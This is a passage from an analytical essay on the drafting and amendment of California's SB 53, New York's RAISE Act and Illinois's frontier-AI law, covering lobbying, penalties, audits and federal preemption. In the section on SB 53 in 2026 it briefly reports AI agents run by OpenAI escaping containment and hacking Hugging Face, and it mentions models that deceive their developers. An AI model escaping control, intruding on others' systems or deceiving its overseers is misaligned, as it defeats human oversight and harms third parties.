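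Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone sincerely held Newsom's stated view, since the bill's critics had spent months demanding that it exempt small models and its supporters had gladly agreed. The blog also considered a more charitable reading, that Newsom wanted to regulate the businesses that apply AI instead of those that develop it. It objected that a terrorist group adapting a powerful model to build a weapon will not obey rules for users, so only the model's developer can prevent the harm. This is a serious argument for covering the largest models, but it does not answer Newsom's point that a smaller model might be dangerous too.

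Ball, who had opposed the bill, suggested afterwards that its supporters break it into smaller pieces and try again. He thought separate proposals on audits, whistleblower protections, or transparency at the leading AI companies might lead to something sensible.

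## Who wrote SB 53

### A different list of sponsors

Secure AI Project joined Encode and Economic Security California Action as a sponsor of SB 53. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not return as a sponsor, and nobody involved seems to have said publicly why. Neither the fund nor its parent is among the registered supporters listed by the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025, or on the much longer list from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that September, though both lists include many other AI-safety groups. After the signing, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credited a "multi-year campaign" to Wiener and the bill's three sponsors. It didn't mention the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had probably supplied much of SB 1047's technical language.

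The people involved changed less between SB 1047 and SB 53 than the organizations did. In its press release on SB 53, Encode AI (2025) quoted Nathan Calvin for Encode and Thomas Woodside for Secure AI Project, both formerly of the Center for AI Safety or its Action Fund.

### A bill about whistleblowers

Wiener's first version of SB 53 covered whistleblower protections and CalCompute and included none of SB 1047's safety protocols or audits. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported some disappointment among AI-safety advocates.

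The sponsors argued for starting with whistleblowers because California's existing protections covered workers who reported illegal conduct. In an established industry, a serious hazard usually involves breaking some rule, but few rules applied to AI companies. In their joint letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors pointed out that an engineer could therefore report something very dangerous but legal and have no protection. They added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal channels for such reports.

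The committee received no opposition in time for its hearing. The Senate passed this modest bill 37–0 in May, before the disclosure rules became the core of SB 53, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of those rules.

### The California Report

Those rules followed the work of the expert group that Newsom set up when he vetoed SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed that bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and issued the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June.

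The experts endorsed no particular bill. Their main idea was "trust but verify". They reasoned that AI companies know the most about their own models, so the state should let them design their safety practices but make them disclose those practices, and outsiders should check the results. The experts argued for disclosure by pointing to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about cancer. Energy companies had predicted the harm from their products in internal documents, and the experts thought independent review might have led governments to act sooner.

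The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended published risk assessments, outside evaluation of models, mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and protection for whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law. It said computing power worked best as a first filter for deciding which developers to examine, and that the state should be able to change both the threshold and the metric it is based on.

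MultiState was surprised at how closely these principles resembled SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The San Francisco Public Press later wrote that the experts had recommended most of that bill's provisions. That is probably an overstatement, because the recommendations that legislative staff quoted when analyzing SB 53 are about producing and checking information, while SB 1047 would also have restricted how developers trained and released their models.

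### The July rewrite

Wiener announced a much larger version of SB 53 on 9 July, three weeks after the working group's final report. In his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the new provisions as drawing on the group's recommendations. Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol, publish a report with each new model, and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to MultiState, Wiener summed up one difference from SB 1047 as "No liability", called the text a "working draft" and invited comments from anyone.

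The best evidence about the drafting is a letter from Secure AI Project and allied groups, which the Assembly privacy committee printed in its July analysis. The groups matched four of the experts' recommendations with parts of the bill. They traced one paragraph, which required a developer to explain why it had decided to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk, to a sentence in the report about "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Other items came from a Stanford index that scores AI companies on transparency.

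The sponsors could say where individual paragraphs came from, so they probably helped write them. This isn't proof, since anyone could have compared the two documents. The sponsors also had a good reason to stress the connection, because Newsom would find it awkward to veto the advice of his own experts.

The committee, chaired by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then added its own provisions with Wiener's agreement. Developers would have to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model dangerous and say whether they could shut it down. From 2030, they would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. Staff noted that the experts had called for outside assessment and that the July text did not require audits. Critics later counted audits among the bill's main losses, but the sponsors had praised the bill on 9 July, before the committee added them.

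The committee also limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare startups. It took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published the week before. The experts had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because a small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done.

### The September amendments

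Legislators rewrote much of the bill between 2 and 5 September, a week before the final votes. The Assembly privacy committee said they had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the version agreed in committee in July with the one Newsom signed.

| Provision | After the July committee amendments | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
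| People with whistleblower protection | Employees and officers, plus contractors and advisers working on catastrophic risk | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
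| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| A model reaching a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | No longer listed |
| Changes to which developers are covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million for any duty | $500 million for the full duties; none for the basic ones |

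The final text cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but under the July scheme the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger for a second time. The first such violation already had a maximum of $1 million, and an unknowing, harmless violation had a maximum of $10,000 and a 30-day chance to fix the problem. The final text sets a single maximum of $1 million for all violations, with the amount depending on severity. A reckless company therefore faces a much smaller penalty than before if it offends again, while a company that files a document late could in theory face a larger one. For a developer with over $500 million in revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

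The loss of public information about internal use may matter more. A company can use its strongest model internally long before releasing it, and committee staff had warned in July that the most serious risks might appear in that period. Under the final text, a large developer sends summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, but the public cannot see them.

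The July version exempted any company with revenue under $100 million, however powerful its model. The final bill is broader in this respect, giving every developer above the computing threshold some basic duties, including reporting incidents.

It is hard to find out who asked for which change. In the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation", which shows that Newsom's staff helped shape the text but not which parts. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener, he could not recall the details, and his office then said it was "unable to answer these questions". The Senate Rules Committee released letters from interested groups but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption. Wiener's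 staff did confirm that he had held talks with TechNet, a technology trade group, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance".

### The dispute over whistleblowers

More is known about the whistleblower provisions because Encode, one of the sponsors, has talked about them. Encode's Sunny Gandhi told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. Gandhi defended narrowing the protections to fewer people, arguing that if too many were covered, some would use them unfairly against the companies. Gandhi also said Encode took the companies' concerns seriously, which is not how critics usually describe the safety groups.

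Other early supporters were unhappy. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, said it was concerning to narrow the group of people who could qualify. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local transparency group, said that if SB 53 turned out to be California's only AI safety law, it was "nowhere near good enough". They had a strong case for covering contractors. The experts had recommended it, the Public Press reported that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and the people hired to test a model for dangerous behavior are often outsiders.

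The Public Press also claimed that the law protects employees who speak up before harm occurs only if they accurately predict a catastrophe. That seems to be a misreading. According to the committee's summary, a covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's disclosure rules. Neither condition requires anyone to have been hurt. The list of incidents, most of which involve injury, mainly determines which employees are covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct, which presumably includes violations of SB 53.

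### What became law

SB 53 applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The framework has to address a list of topics, but developers otherwise decide what it contains.

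All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must also report to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) says only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. Whistleblowers can sue, but they can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). Another firm, Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), says SB 53 overrides local rules on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025. The planning group for CalCompute can start work only if the legislature funds it.

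### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic was the first major AI developer to endorse the bill. In the letter that the Assembly privacy committee printed, the company said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. It argued that SB 53 would make compulsory what it and its main competitors already did, and that without such a law, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. After the signing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was proud to have worked with Wiener "to help bring industry to the table", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. A Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step".

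Most business groups remained opposed, though less fiercely than in 2024. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations, and complained of $1 million fines for "a possible paperwork error". They also objected that the law would leave out small developers with dangerous models, and accurately quoted the experts' California Report in support. However, the revenue threshold that excluded those developers had come from a company's proposal, and it made the law lighter for most of the industry.

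Two months after the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation, argued that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It made four complaints:

- Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on leaks, press reports and the Attorney General's suspicions.
- The commitments need not be any good. A company could in effect publish a framework saying that it does almost nothing about these risks, and it can drop a promise by publishing a new version.
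- Congress might take years to update such a law, whereas California can amend its own fairly easily.
- Even a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

The second complaint is the most serious. Committee staff had described the bill in similar terms, writing that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company would embarrass itself by publishing an empty framework, which offers some protection, but it would not obviously break the law. The group also quoted Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

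### Whose text it was

SB 53 had more authors than SB 1047. If authorship means supplying the text, the sponsors and Wiener's staff probably have the best claim to the July version. Its main parts (a written safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute) had all been in SB 1047, and the sponsors could explain the new versions in detail. The experts supplied the reasons for the bill and several specific requirements. Bauer-Kahan's committee added the audits and the first set of penalties.

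Anthropic's influence on SB 53 is easy to miss because it began before the bill existed. SB 53 largely follows the approach in the company's July 2024 letter about SB 1047, which was to have developers write, publish and follow their own protocols. As the letter requested, the law creates no new regulator and gives developers 15 days to report incidents. Some of the similarity may be coincidence, because the experts reached much the same view of disclosure. But the law resembles the letter more than it resembles SB 1047. It is weaker than Anthropic's proposal in one way, because the company had accepted some liability for a catastrophe that a poor protocol helped to cause.

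The evidence suggests that Wiener, and behind him Newsom, had the final say. Wiener agreed to the committee's additions in July and made or accepted the cuts in September. Calvin had described him as deeply involved in the details of SB 1047, but there is less evidence that he was as involved in the last stage of SB 53. Asked in November 2025 whether the law protected employees who spoke up before any harm, Wiener told the Public Press, "I think it would be before or after". This was roughly right, but he did not sound like someone who had fought over the clause. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so Wiener could hardly ignore what the governor's staff wanted.

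The September negotiations mostly served companies and trade groups. Encode evidently knew what the companies were asking for and was willing to defend at least one of the results. Opponents who say safety groups wrote SB 53 therefore have a reasonable case about the July draft but a much weaker one about the final law.

### The law in 2026

The duties took effect on 1 January 2026. There is little public evidence about compliance, partly because incident reports are confidential and the state's first anonymized summaries are not due until January 2027.

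SB 53's reporting rules were tested when AI agents run by OpenAI escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said this did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Wiener thought this was a mistake and that the original draft would have been better.

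The September amendments may have excluded break-ins at other companies' systems from the bill's definition of a critical safety incident. In July, a loss of control counted as an incident if it damaged property, which the committee's text defined as "tangible or intangible". A break-in might well have qualified, depending on what the agents did in those systems. The final law requires the loss of control to cause death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

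Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) still defend SB 53's basic approach in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the law. Their group included Cuéllar and others who had worked on the California Report. They argue that SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later policy, and that California now has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of them have since moved to organizations that the law affects. Cuéllar went to Anthropic, and Michael Chen went to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

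Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, the day Pho's article appeared. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes both. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve independent organizations to audit AI companies that volunteer. If someone later sues the company, a court can consider the audit but need not treat it as decisive. Starting in 2029, AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so neither restores the requirement removed from SB 53.

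There is no clear sign that SB 53's sponsors were behind these laws. Moses credits the laws to the two legislators and names no outside sponsor. AB 1405 was already before the Assembly in April 2025, months before anyone added audit provisions to SB 53 or took them out.

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and to recommend whether to make independent checks mandatory. Bauer-Kahan introduced another bill, AB 1, on 7 December. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed it the next day, writing that it brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*).

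## Who wrote the RAISE Act, and how the text spread to other states

Of the three bills, the RAISE Act gives the least support to the claim that advocacy groups write frontier AI legislation. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who introduced it in New York, says he drafted it himself and then sent it to the companies it would regulate. He has a master's degree in computer science with a focus on machine learning, and he worked in the technology industry for almost a decade, including several years at the data company Palantir.

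### Bores's drafts

Bores gave a detailed account of the drafting in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* in November 2025. He said he wrote a first draft in August 2024, "sent it around to all of the major developers", and received marked-up edits. He wrote a second version in December and got another round of edits. He received more after publishing the bill in March 2025, and amended it in May and June. He had given much the same account a month earlier in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, adding that some venture capital groups in California had declined to suggest edits and then spent money to kill the bill.

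California's Assembly passed SB 1047 in August 2024, so Bores started work before Newsom vetoed that bill. By the second draft, he could learn from its failure. *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, which Government Technology reprinted from MIT Technology Review, describes an unpublished draft that the latter magazine had seen. The draft kept SB 1047's safety plans, outside audits, and computing and cost thresholds, but dropped the shutdown requirement, the public computing cluster and the new regulator. Bores told the magazine that some criticism of SB 1047 had been in good faith and that he had made "a lot of changes" in response.

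Bores took his bill's central term, "critical harm", and much of its structure from SB 1047, whose sponsors had probably supplied much of that bill's technical language. In this sense, a group could have written part of the RAISE Act without speaking to Bores. But this is a weak kind of authorship, because Bores could keep or discard whatever he liked, and he did a lot of both.

He had reasons to stress his own role. When he spoke to Tech Brew, he was running for Congress and telling voters that his technical background set him apart. It also helped the bill if companies appeared to have already checked it. But those companies could easily have denied the exchanges he described, and the magazine's article confirms that a draft was circulating before he introduced the bill.

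Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying is weakest where a legislator shares a group's goals but can't judge its technical definitions. Bores was better placed than almost any other state legislator to judge them, but his bill still had a loose definition. The March 2025 text published by the New York State Senate counted any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to another frontier model as a frontier model. Distillation means training a new, usually smaller, model to imitate an existing one. The clause set no minimum cost, so it could have covered very small models. The version that passed in June covered distilled models only if the computing had cost more than $5 million.

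### What the advocacy groups did

Encode says on its website that it "formally sponsored and helped pass" SB 53, but only that it "helped pass" the RAISE Act. The wording differs partly because nobody outside the legislature can formally sponsor a bill in New York. Encode also says it "helped pass" a federal law against deepfake pornography, so the phrase could cover anything from drafting to a press campaign.

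Encode's public advocacy is easier to see. It published a list of claims about the RAISE Act that it called misleading, with a reply to each. It answered the claim that the bill would help China overtake the United States by saying that requiring seatbelts in American cars does not put the country at a disadvantage. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who carried the bill in the Senate, also compared it to seatbelts (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). The comparison is too common to be evidence that anyone borrowed it.

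Bores doesn't credit an advocacy group with any of the text in either interview, and the two legislators don't in their joint press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). A group may still have supplied some, since politicians seldom thank their drafters in press releases. Encode or Secure AI Project could have sent Bores edits in the same rounds as the companies. But the only outsiders he describes as marking up his drafts are in the industry.

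The bill also had support well beyond the AI-safety groups. Transformer listed labor groups, startups, investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among the bill's backers. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, celebrated the signing as a victory for a movement to hold their chief executives accountable.

Bores told Transformer that he was motivated by the companies' failure to live up to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, he wanted the bill to turn many of those commitments into law, along with others that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Calvin had given a similar explanation of SB 1047. If both men were right, the companies' own promises were an important source for both bills.

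### From introduction to passage

MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) called Bores's bill the first major AI safety bill of the year. At the time, SB 53 still covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, so for about four months the New York bill was the closer successor to SB 1047.

Before the RAISE Act passed, legislators removed the duty to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The unpublished draft had also protected whistleblowers, but the final law does not.

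The RAISE Act, as passed on 12 June 2025, was stricter than SB 53 would be. It required companies to publish safety protocols describing protections that, if they worked, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", a requirement with no equivalent in SB 53. It also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban went further than Bores's summary of the bill for Tech Brew: "You have to design your own safety plan and stick to it".

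It had little trouble in the legislature. The bill tracker PolicyRisk records a Senate vote of 58–1.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York's legislature can hold a bill for months before sending it to the governor. It sent the RAISE Act to Governor Kathy Hochul on 9 December, nearly six months after passing it. Newsom had signed SB 53 in the meantime. Trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress wanted Hochul to veto the New York bill.

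Hochul instead negotiated a chapter amendment, a second bill that would change the first after she signed it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* notes that no rule requires the legislature to pass the agreed changes, though no legislature has yet broken such an agreement. It also reports that Hochul has used the procedure more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her.

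Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of the bill with California's text. The legislators resisted, and they and Hochul agreed to use SB 53 as the base but keep or add some stricter provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That might explain why she wanted new definitions, but not why she wanted lower fines. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, suggested that she probably preferred the SB 53 approach because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry.

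The legislature passed the amendment it had agreed to. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators introduced it on 6 January 2026, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The Senate had passed it on 28 January, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

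The table compares the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 with the amended law and SB 53. The source for the penalties is Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the sources for most of the other New York provisions are Transformer and the New York State Senate's published text of the amendment.

| Provision | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | SB 53 |
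|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Contents of the safety plan | Protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | How the company handles listed topics, "in detail" | The company's approach to listed topics |
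| Largest penalty | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| State office | No new one | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Existing Office of Emergency Services |

Removing the release ban was probably the most important change. The June text barred a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests showed an unreasonable risk. The amended law instead requires the company to publish a plan that says how it uses test results to decide whether to release a model, and to follow that plan, but the plan can be lenient.

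The new revenue test matters for the few companies that train large models but have little revenue. Transformer pointed out that the June text would probably have covered Safe Superintelligence, which was thought to be training large models without selling anything. Under the amended law, a frontier developer with little revenue has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models but doesn't need a safety framework. The Attorney General can seek the law's main penalties only from large developers, so even those basic duties are hard to enforce.

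New York also copied a weakness from California. The amended law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same limit may have kept the Hugging Face break-ins out of SB 53's reporting rules. In June 2025, Gounardes had said that companies would have to report if a dangerous model was stolen or was "behaving in a dangerous way", which sounds much broader. The new office may be able to fill the gap, because the amended law lets it add reporting requirements by regulation.

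The office is the main thing New York has that California lacks. Large developers must register with it, disclose their main owners and pay fees to cover its costs. The office opened its registration site on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law a week later. The law exempts companies' incident reports from public disclosure, but from 2028 the office must publish anonymized information about them each year.

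### Whose text became law

The amendment repealed the whole article Bores had written and replaced it with a new one. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that the new text in many cases copied SB 53 directly, including most of the legislative findings and many key definitions.

SB 53's sponsors, including Encode, had probably helped write its July draft. When Hochul insisted on California's text, she replaced a bill that Bores says he drafted with a weaker one, even though the California text owed more to advocacy groups. By then, Newsom's staff and the companies had also influenced that text.

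Hochul seems to have had more influence over the final law than either legislator. Bores and Gounardes got her to accept the 72-hour deadline, the new office, higher fines for repeat violations and the words "in detail". But they could not save the ban on release, which limited companies more than any other part of their bill.

### Illinois

There is better evidence from Illinois that an advocacy group shaped a bill outside California. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as substantially modeled on the California and New York laws. The act has the same $500 million revenue threshold as both laws, and the same 72-hour deadline and penalties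 as New York's.

Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which California legislators had removed from SB 53. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that New York already required one audit when a company first grew large enough to qualify. The amended New York text requires no such audit, only that companies describe how they use third parties to assess risks.

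Dougherty names Scott Wisor, Secure AI Project's policy director, as one of the advocates who helped shape the Illinois bill. The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported that later amendments addressed concerns from Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information. So an advocacy group and a company that the bill would regulate both influenced the amendments, though it isn't clear who asked for which changes.

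Encode says it helped pass this bill too and appeared beside Pritzker at the signing. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The trade group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without a national standard to guide them. The House passed the bill unanimously, and five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

The audit is narrower than TechNet's objection suggests, though TechNet had a point about standards. Wisor explained to Dougherty that the auditor checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. A company with a poor framework could pass the audit and still release something dangerous. Wisor said the next step would be for outsiders to assess the risks themselves and judge whether a model was ready for release.

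Reports differ on when the Illinois law starts. Dougherty gives 1 January 2028, but Latham & Watkins says the law takes effect a year earlier and only some duties, including the audits, begin in 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, also describes two stages.

OpenAI's support is a large change from 2024, when it opposed SB 1047. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said its policy was now to pass a series of similar state laws. Another OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that aligned laws in three large states could create a "de facto national direction of travel". The sponsors' template had become useful to a company that wanted uniform rules, and that probably explains the template's spread at least as well as the groups' lobbying does.

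Legislators in other states have proposed similar bills. Phillips-Robins and Singer mention bills in Michigan and Utah that overlap with SB 53, and Bores told Tech Brew of efforts in Massachusetts, Vermont and Colorado. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published *Regulating the Frontier*, which compares the three laws that states had enacted by then, those of California, New York and Illinois. The report calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for more prescriptive rules.

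### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could displace all three laws by passing its own, which is called preemption. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress removed the moratorium before passing the bill, as Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) notes. A second attempt failed later that year.

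Encode claims a central part in these defeats, saying that it "built and still run[s]" the coalition against congressional attempts to block state AI laws. This is its own account, and many others had reasons to resist, including state legislators who would have lost the power to act. But the claim is much stronger than the one Encode makes about the RAISE Act. The group may have done more for New York's law by helping to stop Congress from blocking state laws than by anything it did in Albany.

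President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Three days earlier, Gounardes and Bores, the legislators behind the RAISE Act, had attacked the plan in *Trump's Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway* (2025). Hochul signed their bill eight days after the order.

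An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Phillips-Robins and Singer thought this one would probably do little to block the RAISE Act without help from Congress. The order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI, but they thought the commission probably lacked the authority to override state law on the subject. They also noted that a leaked draft had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, while the published order did not.

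The main argument for preemption is that companies would otherwise face conflicting rules in different states. Bores accepts that 50 permanent sets of rules would be bad, and says he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. He argues that states should experiment first because they move faster, noting that New York passed 774 laws in 2023 and Congress 27. Wiley describes the amended RAISE Act as "another unique state standard", while Phillips-Robins and Singer think its similarity to SB 53 has so far spared companies much extra work. The second view seems more accurate for frontier models, since a company can use much the same framework in all three states. It will still have to meet different reporting deadlines and, in Illinois, hire an auditor.

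Under the amended RAISE Act, the new office can also let companies follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of New York's. The federal rules, whether adopted by Congress or an agency, must be at least as strict, and companies must send copies of their reports to the state.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of such a standard, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In return, "large frontier developers" would have to write and carry out plans for managing risks before releasing new models, and report critical safety incidents to a federal center. Although the bill is meant to suspend the state laws, these terms and duties closely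 resemble SB 53's. The bill would also require audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft, Tech Times reported. An AI-safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

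None of them had become a comprehensive federal law by late October, when Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the main test of how far the federal government could go. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so any bill to override the states will need their support from January 2027, the month New York's law takes effect.

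## Whether the sponsors' view of near-term catastrophe was fringe

Outside groups help write many of California's laws, so it isn't much of an objection that AI-safety groups helped write SB 1047 and SB 53. Opponents minded because of what those particular groups believed. Few of them set out the whole argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI-safety groups wrote the bills.
2. Those groups believe that AI may soon cause a catastrophe.
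3. Few informed people share that belief.
4. The bills make sense only if the belief is true.
5. So the bills should not become law.

Ball came closest to making the full claim in the summer of 2024. Ball credited the Center for AI Safety with drafting SB 1047, which goes further than the evidence supports, and wrote that the bill's supporters were "a small part of the AI world" and had built a "doomer echo chamber".

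Other critics made only part of this argument. Pirate Wires wrote that the center "believes AI poses a risk of human extinction". From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* suggested that supporters were using dirty tactics either because they thought doomsday was imminent or because they were losing public support. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the push to regulate AI research on "a handful of delusional think tanks", a quote The Stack ran under the headline *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech*. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of SB 1047's backers with ties to effective altruism.

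Two partners at Andreessen Horowitz attacked the belief that catastrophe was near. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, complained that legislators were preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns". Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, called the many worries about AI "quite divorced from reality".

Supporters sometimes made the opponents' case easier to argue. Astral Codex Ten, for example, described SB 1047 as a bill to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes", but the bill's text is a better guide to the assumptions it relied on.

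### Three beliefs behind one word

Goldman describes "doomers" as pessimists who want guardrails against AI's alleged existential risk to humanity. Opponents of the bills used the word more loosely, for almost anyone who worried about an AI catastrophe. It runs together three beliefs:

- AI could cause human extinction, or permanently take the future out of human hands.
- AI could help people cause a mass-casualty event, such as an engineered pandemic.
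- One of these could happen within a few years.

A person can accept some of the three without accepting them all. A biologist might worry that a terrorist will use AI to make a virus next year but dismiss talk of extinction. A philosopher might put the risk of extinction at 10% this century but expect nothing dramatic before 2050. Even Midha, who thought it "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction, accepted that models may let attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

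### What the sponsors said
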